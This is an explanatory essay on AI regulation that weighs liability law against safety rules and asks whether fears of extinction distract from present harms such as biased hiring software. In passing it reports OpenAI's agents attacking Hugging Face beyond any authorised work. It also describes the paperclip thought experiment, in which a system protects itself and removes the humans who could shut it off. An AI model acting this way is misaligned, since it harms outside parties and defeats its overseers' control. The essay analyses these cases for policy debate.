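# Why AI needs regulation, and whether speculative long-range risks distract from governing it now

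## What the disagreement is about

AI regulation consists of the laws, duties and formal promises that limit how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Over the past decade, governments developed many of these tools for software that scores or sorts people, such as programs that rank job applicants. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, much of the public argument has been about a different worry, that far more capable systems could escape human control and, at the extreme, end human life. Many people who want rules for AI disagree sharply about whether the law should address that worry at all.

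The disagreement is over a view that AI always needs regulation, as does any technology that can hurt people who never agreed to use it, but that focusing on remote scenarios can direct regulation toward the wrong problems. On this view, some problems make no sense to regulate, either because they may never arise or because nobody understands them well enough to write a rule that would help. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, holds roughly this view. It welcomes the new energy for AI rules and adds that "freakouts do not generally produce good policy outcomes". The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the columnist Rikki Schlott that he agrees AI needs regulation, but that he is terrified by the prospect of legislators acting out of fear on something they don't understand.

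The opposing view is that such scenarios deserve attention now. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than all humans, without knowing how to do so safely. One can hold this view without being as sure as Scher that superintelligence would end in catastrophe. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) argues for slowing down only on the grounds that the risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. Preparation also takes time, since a government can't train inspectors or negotiate a treaty at short notice.

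The two sides mainly disagree about whether a scenario that nobody can yet test should change what the law requires this year. Their views are partly compatible, since someone can think that loss of control over AI deserves years of preparation and also think that a particular bill to prevent it is foolish.

### What counts as regulation

Binding law means rules that a court or an agency can enforce. It includes ex ante rules, which impose duties such as tests, audits or licences before any harm occurs, and liability, which is the duty to pay for harm afterwards. Voluntary commitments are promises that nobody can legally compel a company to keep.

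One example of ex ante regulation is a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took to federal lawmakers in October 2026. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, summarizes its terms from a Politico report. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Merchant calls the bill a bad joke. It would not cover a program that wrongly turned away ten thousand job applicants.

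Liability needs no new statute because, as Lina Khan notes in *Slippery slop*, product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies. She adds that several judges have found such suits viable at the initial stage. The obvious example of voluntary commitments is the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI executives promised internal controls, outside audits and broader board oversight. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) calls it a useful start. Khan is less impressed, and points to Meta, whose self-governance from about 2018 seemed to her to be mostly a way to hold off government scrutiny. The choice of tool matters here because liability applies only after harm has occurred, and a lawsuit may no longer be possible after an irreversible catastrophe.

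Several other terms recur in the debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest model behind ChatGPT. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An externality is a cost that a transaction imposes on someone outside it. The attack is an example, because Hugging Face had not ordered the work the agents were doing. Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them, for instance when large companies back a licence that small rivals can't afford.

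A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, as export controls on advanced chips try to do. Resilience is society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, a hospital might keep paper records in case an attack takes down its computers.

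### How soon, how certain, how large

People usually describe the dispute as near-term harms versus long-range risks. Near-term harms are harms that AI systems cause today or are about to cause, such as discrimination, fraud or deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people). Long-range risks are possible large-scale harms from systems more capable than today's. These labels combine three questions that have separate answers.

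| Harm | How soon | How certain | How large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Already here | Well established in kind; varies by product | Serious for each applicant, and courts can order a remedy |
| AI-aided cyberattack | Already here; worse versions may follow | Certain for ordinary attacks, open for the worst ones | From one firm's data to essential services across a country |
| Gradual loss of press and democratic institutions | Perhaps under way, with no clear date | Plausible, though hard to pin on AI | Small at each step, possibly irreversible in sum |
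| Loss of control over AI | A few years away, decades away or never | Deeply disputed | Up to human extinction |

Biased hiring software and loss of control sit at opposite ends of all three scales, which is probably why they are the usual examples. Cyberattacks don't fit this pattern. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* recounts how a security firm used AI tools in October 2026 to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the web. Hacking attempts surged after the disclosure, and four European governments temporarily took official websites offline. Nobody knows how bad the worst such attack could be. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* uses the term "crisis risks" for mid-sized harms, events that could cause panic and even deaths without ending civilization.

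People disagree more about how certain the long-range risks are than about when they would arrive. If astronomers had found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2040, hardly anyone would call it a distraction from present problems. Critics of talk about AI takeover object that there is no comparable evidence for it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a risk speculative when its true level may be zero and research could settle whether it is. Airliner crashes are rare but not speculative in this sense, because everyone knows that the rate is above zero.

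Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are measures of opinion. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half put the chance of extinction, or of similarly permanent disempowerment, at 10% or more. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, gives a 0% chance that 2030 will be the end of the world, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. Because his estimate is tied to a date, it can't be compared directly with the survey's. In Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*, the computing professor Hussein Abbass dismisses all such percentages as "absolutely unscientific". In the same article, Stuart Russell, a prominent voice on AI safety, says that existential fears do not concern current systems and that human misuse is the greater risk over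 the next year or two. The survey shows legislators that the worry is common among researchers, but it doesn't establish that the risk is above zero.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The slow loss of institutions fits the usual labels worst, and a philosophical distinction helps to place it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Most writing on the subject describes one abrupt event. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this view the decisive hypothesis. Its best-known illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. The thought experiment assumes that intelligence can go with any final goal, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources. The system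 therefore removes the humans who might switch it off, though it bears them no malice.

Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions weaken society past a threshold, after which a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She draws on systems analysis to explain how local failures spread through the links between economic, political and military systems, and how feedback loops amplify them. In her fictional scenario for 2040, deepfakes have ruined public debate, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

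If Kasirzadeh is right, a rule about insecure devices or deepfakes may also reduce existential risk, and much of the disagreement between the camps rests on a false division. But the scenario is a thought experiment and provides little evidence about probability. She grants that not every social harm has existential implications and leaves the thresholds to other work, so legislators get no list of the harms that deserve extra urgency. The scenario's last step, irreversible collapse, is also about as speculative as the paperclip story, though anyone can observe the early steps.

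In *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*, Mathew Ingram reports a related point from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. She expects AI to do its damage by slowly breaking social conventions around effort, authenticity and credibility, and she thinks early conversations about a disruptive technology usually focus on the wrong things. That criticism could apply to confident lists of near-term harms as well as to long-range speculation.

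### Four meanings of "distraction"

The distraction claim is that attention to long-range risks reduces the attention, money or law devoted to near-term harms. Philip Ball makes this claim in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). People who agree with him can mean four different things, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

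Critics who call long-range risks a distraction may mean that people frightened by them worry less about ordinary harms. Researchers can test this by showing extinction headlines to some participants and not to others, then asking everyone about bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. But concern about an issue differs from its salience, which is how highly people rank it against other issues. For example, a voter may be alarmed by deepfakes but still choose a candidate based on rents.

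People who say that long-range risks are a distraction may mean that they draw money away from work on present harms. Foundations could move their grants to research on superintelligence even if public worry about discrimination held steady. Grant records and research budgets would show such a shift, but there must also be some reason to think the money would otherwise have gone to near-term harms rather than to an unrelated cause such as malaria.

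A third complaint is that a hearing on extinction may take legislative time from a bill on tenant screening. Counts of bills and hearings over several years can help test this. In *The AI distraction machine*, Geoff Mulgan (2026) also questions motives, arguing that technology leaders promote ethics centres and safety testing as a substitute for enforceable rules. His main example is Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley. Alexander replies that the leaders who warn about long-range risks gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. Neither argument settles the complaint about time, because even sincere warnings can displace other legislative work.

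Finally, lawmakers may regulate the wrong things even when concern, money and time do not decline. This is the charge in the two-part position. Surveys cannot test it, so one has to compare what a statute covers with the harms that occur. A duty that depends on a compute threshold, for example, will cover a huge model that has hurt nobody but not a small hiring program that has hurt people. Rules written for present harms can also become outdated as the technology changes. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that policymakers built many of their tools for predictive AI, and that some of the assumptions behind those tools fail for generative AI, which produces text or images.

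### From 2016 to 2026

The quarrel is older than ChatGPT, and its main dates are these.

- 2016: Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo published a comment in *Nature* on a "blind spot" in AI research. Hoes and Gilardi cite it for the concern that misguided fears about AI may divert resources in unproductive directions.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.
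- May 2023: Leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
- Later in 2023: A *Nature* editorial asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, pointed instead to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination.
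- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models. That December the investor Martin Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, recalled the relief at the veto among those who shared his view.
- April 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor set out their worldview in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which likens AI to electricity and rejects a sudden leap to superintelligence. One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accused them of understating its impact.
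- October 2025: A new statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be done safely. *Generative AI is a societal disaster* objected that the statement was filling the press while a deepfake shook Ireland's presidential election.
- July to September 2026: Jason Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, begins his chronicle of the latest round with the Hugging Face attack. On 8 September a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit Anthropic with a warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress.
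- November 2026: Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned that humanity might lose control of self-improving AI, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.
- Around the start of December 2026: Anthropic delayed its next model for the sake of safety and security. Days earlier, according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*, an apparently AI-aided cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline.

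### Who holds which view

Some industry leaders agree with critics of the industry that extreme scenarios require action now. MIRI, Russell and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton hold this view, as does Amodei, whose call for a slower pace drew support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence.

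Ball, Bender, Hanna and Merchant want to put present harms first, and they distrust the industry's warnings. In the Prospect article *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and that interviewers believe its insiders too readily.

A looser group wants regulation but rejects the apocalyptic case for it. It includes Etzioni and The Korea Times, which asks Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and to clarify who pays for harm to outsiders. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* predicts that the necessary measures will be "closer at hand and less sweeping" than either the alarmists or their critics suppose. The "p(Doom)" in its title is shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe.

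Others argue that governments don't have to choose between addressing current harms and preparing for long-range risks. A writer in Lawfare argues that rules for immediate harms can lay the groundwork for regulating more advanced systems. *Radical Optionality* proposes that the government avoid heavy rules in the short term while it gathers the information and acquires the legal authority to act competently later.

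Others want little or no new regulation. A commentary in Fortune (2024) suggested that the best policy for human welfare might be to invest aggressively in AI "rather than to encumber it". President Donald Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation and prefers a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. He says he has no concerns about extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown and sees capture and centralized control of AI as the biggest danger. Huang relies on existing law and suspects that companies calling for a slowdown want relief from liability under it.

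## The case for regulating AI, and the case that existing law is enough

A good argument supports Huang's confidence in existing law. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm whenever prevention costs less, and no official has to tell it how. The usual case for regulation is that this incentive fails in several known ways, most of which affect AI. That case does not depend on superintelligence. A columnist at Talking Points Memo who calls predictions of extinction "a big distraction" still concludes that AI clearly needs oversight, and complains that the United States hardly considers externalities when it regulates technology.

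### When lawsuits are enough

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the Harvard economist Shavell (1983) set out four considerations that decide whether a society should control a danger through lawsuits or safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, how likely victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought societies had mostly chosen sensibly, leaving typical accidents to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

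Much of what goes wrong with AI today looks like the typical accident. A chatbot invents a refund policy, a customer relies on it, and the company pays. Developers also know far more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to leave precautions to them. Insurance probably covers many of these losses already. According to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, brokers expect existing policies to respond to most of the AI losses that have occurred so far, although insurers have begun to add exclusions. (Trout works for an AI insurer and so has an interest in the subject.)

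Liability works less well when firms can't pay or victims don't sue. Shavell modeled both problems in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A firm spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, the socially optimal level of care minimizes x + p(x) × h. The firm actually minimizes x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues and y is everything the firm owns. The two expressions are the same when a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full, so liability alone is enough in that case. If either condition fails, the firm takes too little care.

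Regulation also has a weakness in this model. The regulator can't see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all of them, and the safest firms spend too much on precautions while the most dangerous spend too little. Shavell concluded that using both tools together is usually best. The standard can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier firms to exceed it. By this reasoning, safety rules may still be needed even if liability law applies to AI.

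### A firm that cannot pay

A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it is liable for. Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a possible $30,000 one. His main example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build a plant it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

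An example with made-up numbers shows how this could work in AI. A developer with $1 billion in assets can release a model that will earn it $30 million. The release carries a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm to other people, so the expected harm is $50 million. If the $30 million is the whole benefit, the release leaves society $20 million worse off on average. But the developer can't pay more than its $1 billion, so on average it pays only $10 million and gains $20 million by going ahead.

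Now suppose that $9 million of extra testing would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.2%. The expected harm would fall by $40 million, so the testing would be worthwhile for society. But the developer's expected payment would fall only from $10 million to $2 million. It would spend $9 million to save $8 million, so it would skip the testing. Different rules would change its decision as follows.

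| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability (it pays for any harm it causes) | Releases without testing | $20M | −$20M |
| Negligence (it pays only if careless), where courts accept the test as proper care | Tests, then releases | $21M | $11M |
| Compulsory full insurance, and the insurer can check the testing | Tests, then releases | $11M | $11M |
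| Compulsory full insurance, and the insurer can't check | Doesn't release | $0 | $0 |
| Mandatory audit to confirm the testing | Tests, then releases | $19M | $11M |
| Capital requirement of $5 billion | Can't release | $0 | $0 |

Negligence law gives developers a reason to test properly, because a developer that does so owes nothing even if disaster follows. Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is milder under a negligence rule for the same reason. This supports relying on existing law, but it depends on courts knowing what counts as proper testing of a frontier model, which engineers haven't settled among themselves, and on developers being able to predict what a court will decide.

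Insurance makes the developer pay now for the risk of a remote disaster. At a fair price, full cover costs $50 million without the test and $10 million with it, so the developer tests. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has tested, it charges $50 million either way, and the developer abandons a worthwhile release. Shavell also identified a worse outcome. If the release would earn $60 million and the test cost only $5 million, an uninsured developer would test, because the test saves it $8 million in expected payments. A fully insured developer whose insurer couldn't check would save the $5 million and release the model untested. The benefit of compulsory insurance therefore depends on how well insurers can check whether developers have tested.

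A capital requirement gives the right incentives to any firm rich enough to meet it, but it shuts out the $1 billion developer, even though that developer's release would have been worth $11 million to society after testing. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, identifies this as a general drawback of such rules. An audit doesn't require the developer to be rich, but someone in government has to choose the right test. An audit also doesn't stop releases that would be bad for society even after testing. If this model would earn only $15 million, an audited developer would still gain $4 million by releasing it, while society would lose $4 million.

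### Where insurers stop

The $1 billion developer resembles a small AI company more than a large one. Trout asked which frontier firms could survive a sudden $20 billion judgment, since that seems to be about the most that commercial insurers will cover for any one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, because each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. On the 2025 figures, it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, because that depended on whether their investors would put in more money. Both have grown a great deal since. Trout had argued in earlier work that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that it isn't.

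For the largest firms, then, inability to pay matters only if the harm is enormous. But liability deters less as disasters get larger and rarer, even when the expected harm stays the same. Suppose the model in the example had a 0.1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm would still be $50 million, but the $1 billion developer would expect to pay only $1 million. Commercial insurance wouldn't close the gap. A $20 billion policy would cost $20 million at a fair price, and the developer would still gain $9 million from a release that costs society a net $20 million.

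Real policies cover even less than this. Trout writes that existing ones almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they limit what the insurer pays for any single claim. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a warning from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that cyber losses could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb. As of 2022, Lloyd's did not insure against severe state-backed cyberattacks. Insurers also avoid risks that they can't price and losses that would strike all their customers at once, so these exclusions don't show that such losses are likely. But they do mean that, unless something changes, private insurers won't press AI developers to prevent the largest accidents.

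Trout proposes a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a specialist insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not satisfy the law by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout reasons that an insurer, unlike the developers, doesn't have to choose between safety research and a faster product launch, so it can insist on precautions that each developer would be tempted to skip.

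### Careful firms can lose customers

Markets sometimes reward safety without help from the law. Trout's example is hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to state falsehoods as fact. Banks won't hand important work to a model that makes things up, so whichever company fixes the problem stands to win a lot of business.

Market pressure encourages developers to be careful when customers can notice faults. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic models can quickly compare their prices and speed, but it can't easily find out which developer looked harder for rare failures. If buyers can't see the difference, they won't pay extra for it, and the more careful developer can't recover what it spent. The incentive is weaker still when an accident would hurt someone who isn't a customer.

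Competition can then make matters worse. In a hypothetical case, two firms each decide whether to test a new model fully or cut testing short. Each would earn $10 million if both tested fully. A firm that cuts testing reaches the market sooner and takes $8 million of business from a rival that is still testing, but it also bears $4 million in expected accident costs, such as lawsuits and lost trust. If both cut testing, neither gets a lead and both bear the accident costs.

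| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests fully** | A $10M, B $10M | A $2M, B $14M |
| **Firm A cuts testing** | A $14M, B $2M | A $6M, B $6M |

Firm A and Firm B each earn $4 million more by cutting their testing, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut it and earn $6 million each, although each would earn $10 million if neither did. A rule requiring both to test would leave each firm $4 million better off, before counting any benefit to the public. A private promise might not last, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

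The AI industry's incentives look similar, though a payoff table can only show why a firm would be tempted to cut testing, not how often firms do so. Talking Points Memo compares the situation to a Manhattan Project in which the government offers private contractors a trillion-dollar prize for the first bomb and sets no safety rules. Trout points to reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and to OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but this is weak evidence, since researchers in most fields would probably like more of the budget. However, Anthropic's delay of its next model suggests that a firm will sometimes accept going slower than its rivals.

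### Harms that nobody sues over

If a pricing program overcharges ten million people by $5 each, the total harm is $50 million, but hardly anyone has a reason to sue. The chance of a suit, q in Shavell's formula, is close to zero, and the firm's wealth makes no difference. Class actions exist partly to solve this problem, but they need an identifiable culprit and an injury that a court can trace. A job applicant may never learn that a program screened her out, let alone that it screened out people like her more often than others. An auditor who can examine thousands of decisions together is much more likely to find the pattern.

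Some harms give nobody a legal claim. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that chatbots send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines do, which speeds the decline of journalism. A publisher might sue for copyright infringement, but residents of a town that has lost its last reporter can't sue anyone over the corruption that went unreported.

The law can also fail victims whose injuries are large and obvious. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) discusses kinds of harm that nobody could have foreseen, for which current rules may hold no one responsible, and cases too complicated to be worth litigating. It proposes a compensation fund, which would help the victims but wouldn't make developers more careful unless the riskier ones had to pay more into it. Some legal scholars therefore prefer rules that apply before harm occurs. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025)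 attributes to Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, among others, the argument that such rules let society take a collective approach to how a system is designed. A lawsuit usually compensates one claimant for one injury after the design is in use.

### Too early, then too late

When to regulate is still an open question. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that there is rarely a good moment. While a technology is young, a government could easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. In Collingridge's words, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the harms are clear, people have built their work around the technology. A hospital that has reorganized its emergency department around a triage model,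 for example, will find it hard to remove the model even if a later study finds that it does harm.

Both sides can use the dilemma, because it gives a reason to act before the technology becomes entrenched and an equally good reason to distrust early rules. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers cite the problem far more often than they engage with Collingridge's answers to it. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, so that they never depend on one, and to favour decisions that are easy to reverse. This advice doesn't require anyone to forecast the harm correctly. For example, a city that buys software from three suppliers on short contracts can drop one when a fault appears.

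History suggests that governments usually err by acting late. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* lists American examples.

- Gold miners in California used jets of high-pressure water to blast away hillsides. Mark Twain was describing the ruined landscape in 1872, but the practice went on until a court in effect banned it in 1884.
- Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, five years after the stock market crash.
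- Doctors had identified black lung disease in the mid-19th century. Federal oversight of its cause, the inhalation of coal dust, began in 1969.

These cases don't all support Collingridge. Ignorance explains little of the delay over black lung, because the disease had been known for about a century before the federal government acted. Miners needed a government willing to impose costs on mine owners more than they needed better forecasts. A judge banned hydraulic mining without a new statute, which is a partial success for existing law, but the ban came after the damage to the Sacramento Valley. Because the list includes only failures, it can't show how often early rules have prevented a disaster or blocked something useful.

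### The case for enforcing the laws we have

Clément Delangue has better standing than most to argue that existing law is enough, because he runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. He told Politico that the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and that he isn't sure anyone needs to "reinvent the wheel" (reported in Townhall, 2026). He wants courts to enforce existing cyberattack law against AI-enabled attacks, with penalties that reflect the damage done and the risk to society.

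The same argument applies beyond hacking. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law whether a manager or a program makes the decision. Khan is right that product liability and consumer protection law cover AI companies too. These laws also have a practical advantage over new ones, because judges and lawyers already know how they work and companies can't easily claim to be surprised by them.

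But the Hugging Face attack is close to the ideal case for liability. The victim was a technology company that could detect the intrusion and afford lawyers, and the culprit came forward and had money. The argument is much less convincing for a harm spread over millions of people, or for one that would bankrupt the company responsible. Existing law could be hard to apply even in Delangue's own case. The main American computer-crime statute covers people who break into systems knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI denies that it meant its agents to do so. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, replies in the Los Angeles Times that people who want to avoid responsibility often say this, and that prosecutors should investigate what happened. She is surely right that they should investigate, but the outcome is hard to predict. Delangue himself says that the law needs adapting to AI, so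 he and moderate supporters of regulation may not disagree by much.

Townhall adds the objection that new rules would give the market to the dominant companies and drive out their open-source rivals. Some rules would do this. A $5 billion capital requirement would exclude nearly every small developer, and a $9 million audit would be a trivial expense for Google but could bankrupt a startup. Yet small firms, which can least afford to comply with such rules, are also the most likely to be unable to pay court-awarded damages, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them least. Legislators can reduce this conflict by basing a company's duties on how dangerous a particular use is, which spares small firms that make something harmless.

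### Agencies that outgrow their purpose

The economist Robin Hanson worries more about how AI regulation would grow than about the first rules. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he observes that regulatory agencies tend to expand their scope even when technology and public opinion don't change, and AI is changing fast. Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year over the past four years. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost $10,000 in two years. A rule that covers every system above a given level of ability might therefore apply to a few companies at first and to thousands soon afterwards. There is also no clear line between AI and other software, so an AI agency could end up supervising most of computing. Hanson thinks effective control would eventually require something like a world government.

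This is a serious objection to his main target, rules that try to keep AI below a fixed level of power, but it is much weaker against duties that depend on how AI is used. A requirement to test software that makes medical diagnoses doesn't start to cover video games when computing gets cheaper. A legislature can also give a law an expiry date, so the agency has to justify its powers again, although agencies are often good at winning renewals.

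Hanson's own standards allow a fair amount of regulation. He says it works best on concrete examples of things going wrong and worst on vague, broad fears. Fraud, hacking and discriminatory hiring are concrete examples. He also says regulation works badly when technology is changing quickly, which counts against detailed technical rules even for these harms. His usual remedy for a system that escapes its owner's control and hurts someone is legal liability, so he has the same difficulty as Delangue with harms that are too large to pay for or too diffuse to bring to court. Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem can justify an unreliable remedy, so the disagreement is about how bad the problem is.

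### Laws written in fear

A libertarian version of the objection is about legislating in response to public fear. On the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Schlott says she becomes suspicious when everyone is suddenly passionate about an issue, and notes that a recent AI conference brought together Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. Etzioni told her that "cynical forces" were fanning public fear and that politicians would exploit it to get elected. He wanted good solutions rather than popular ones, and said human stupidity worried him more than artificial intelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Schlott also interviewed, as the pessimist, agreed with him that AI needs regulation.

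Etzioni is right that frightened people write bad laws, but waiting doesn't solve this problem. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission after the 1929 crash, when the public was angry and many people had lost their savings. If legislators do nothing about AI until a disaster, they will write the rules when people are most frightened and impatient. Anyone who worries about panicked lawmaking has a reason to want some limited rules in place beforehand. Etzioni's other concern, that legislators don't understand AI, is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma and is harder to answer. It is a reason to prefer laws that make companies report what they know over laws that tell them how to build a model.

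### What the companies want from regulation

The companies that ask for regulation disagree about how strict it should be. Amodei has called for serious and binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. Altman told Politico that he prefers a "lighter touch" and that the world should accept some bad outcomes to get the technology's benefits. Requests for regulation may have an innocent explanation. As the payoff table shows, a company that would like to test more has a reason to want a rule that also binds its competitors. This doesn't settle whether the industry's warnings are sincere.

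The Los Angeles Times is more suspicious and focuses on who would do the regulating. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would give the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards institute NIST. Nearly every AI company already belongs to a NIST consortium on AI standards, so the centre might struggle to be independent of the firms it oversees. The newspaper compares this to 2022, when the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried asked Congress for regulation. He favoured an underfunded and overworked regulator over one that was well funded and sceptical of his industry.

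The choice of regulator also affects the lawsuits that defenders of existing law rely on. Under a negligence rule, courts often look to official standards when deciding whether a developer took proper care. A weak standard that the companies helped write could allow a careless release and then help the developer defend itself in court.

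## The view that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Since at least 2016, some of the strongest supporters of AI regulation have argued that fear of a distant catastrophe makes good rules harder to get. They think problems such as biased software and surveillance get too little attention because so many people talk about extinction. The argument was at first about research, and shifted to law in 2023.

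### From research priorities to law

Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote their comment in *Nature* after helping organize White House workshops on the future of AI. Hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI systems, but researchers had no agreed way to measure how those systems affected people over time. One example was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations, but it instructed doctors to send patients with asthma home, even though asthma put them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records used to train the program to identify who needed further care.

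Crawford and Calo called more for research than for legislation. They wanted governments, foundations and companies to pay for "social-systems analysis", meaning research into how an AI system affects everyone it touches. They objected to stories about machines taking over, and also to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom a runaway trolley should kill, which commentators had applied to self-driving cars. The thought experiment does not help anyone decide whether to spend money on public transport instead of self-driving cars. Their objection was therefore to hypothetical cases in general. They asserted that such cases distracted researchers, but they did not measure the effect.

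In mid-2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, critics extended the complaint to lawmaking. Meredith Whittaker, who heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Context that she wanted limits on how much data companies can collect, and that the best hopes were privacy laws and labour organizing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, said a science-fiction narrative was distracting people from problems they could start working on immediately. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender accused corporate labs of using bad research to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They wanted policy to draw on independent studies of what automated systems do to workers, poor families and heavily policed communities.

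*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) attributes two complaints to a *Nature* editorial of June 2023. The first is that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. In a passage from her book *Unmasking AI*, reprinted in AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini wrote that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She suggested that governments worried about deadly AI should ban lethal autonomous weapons.

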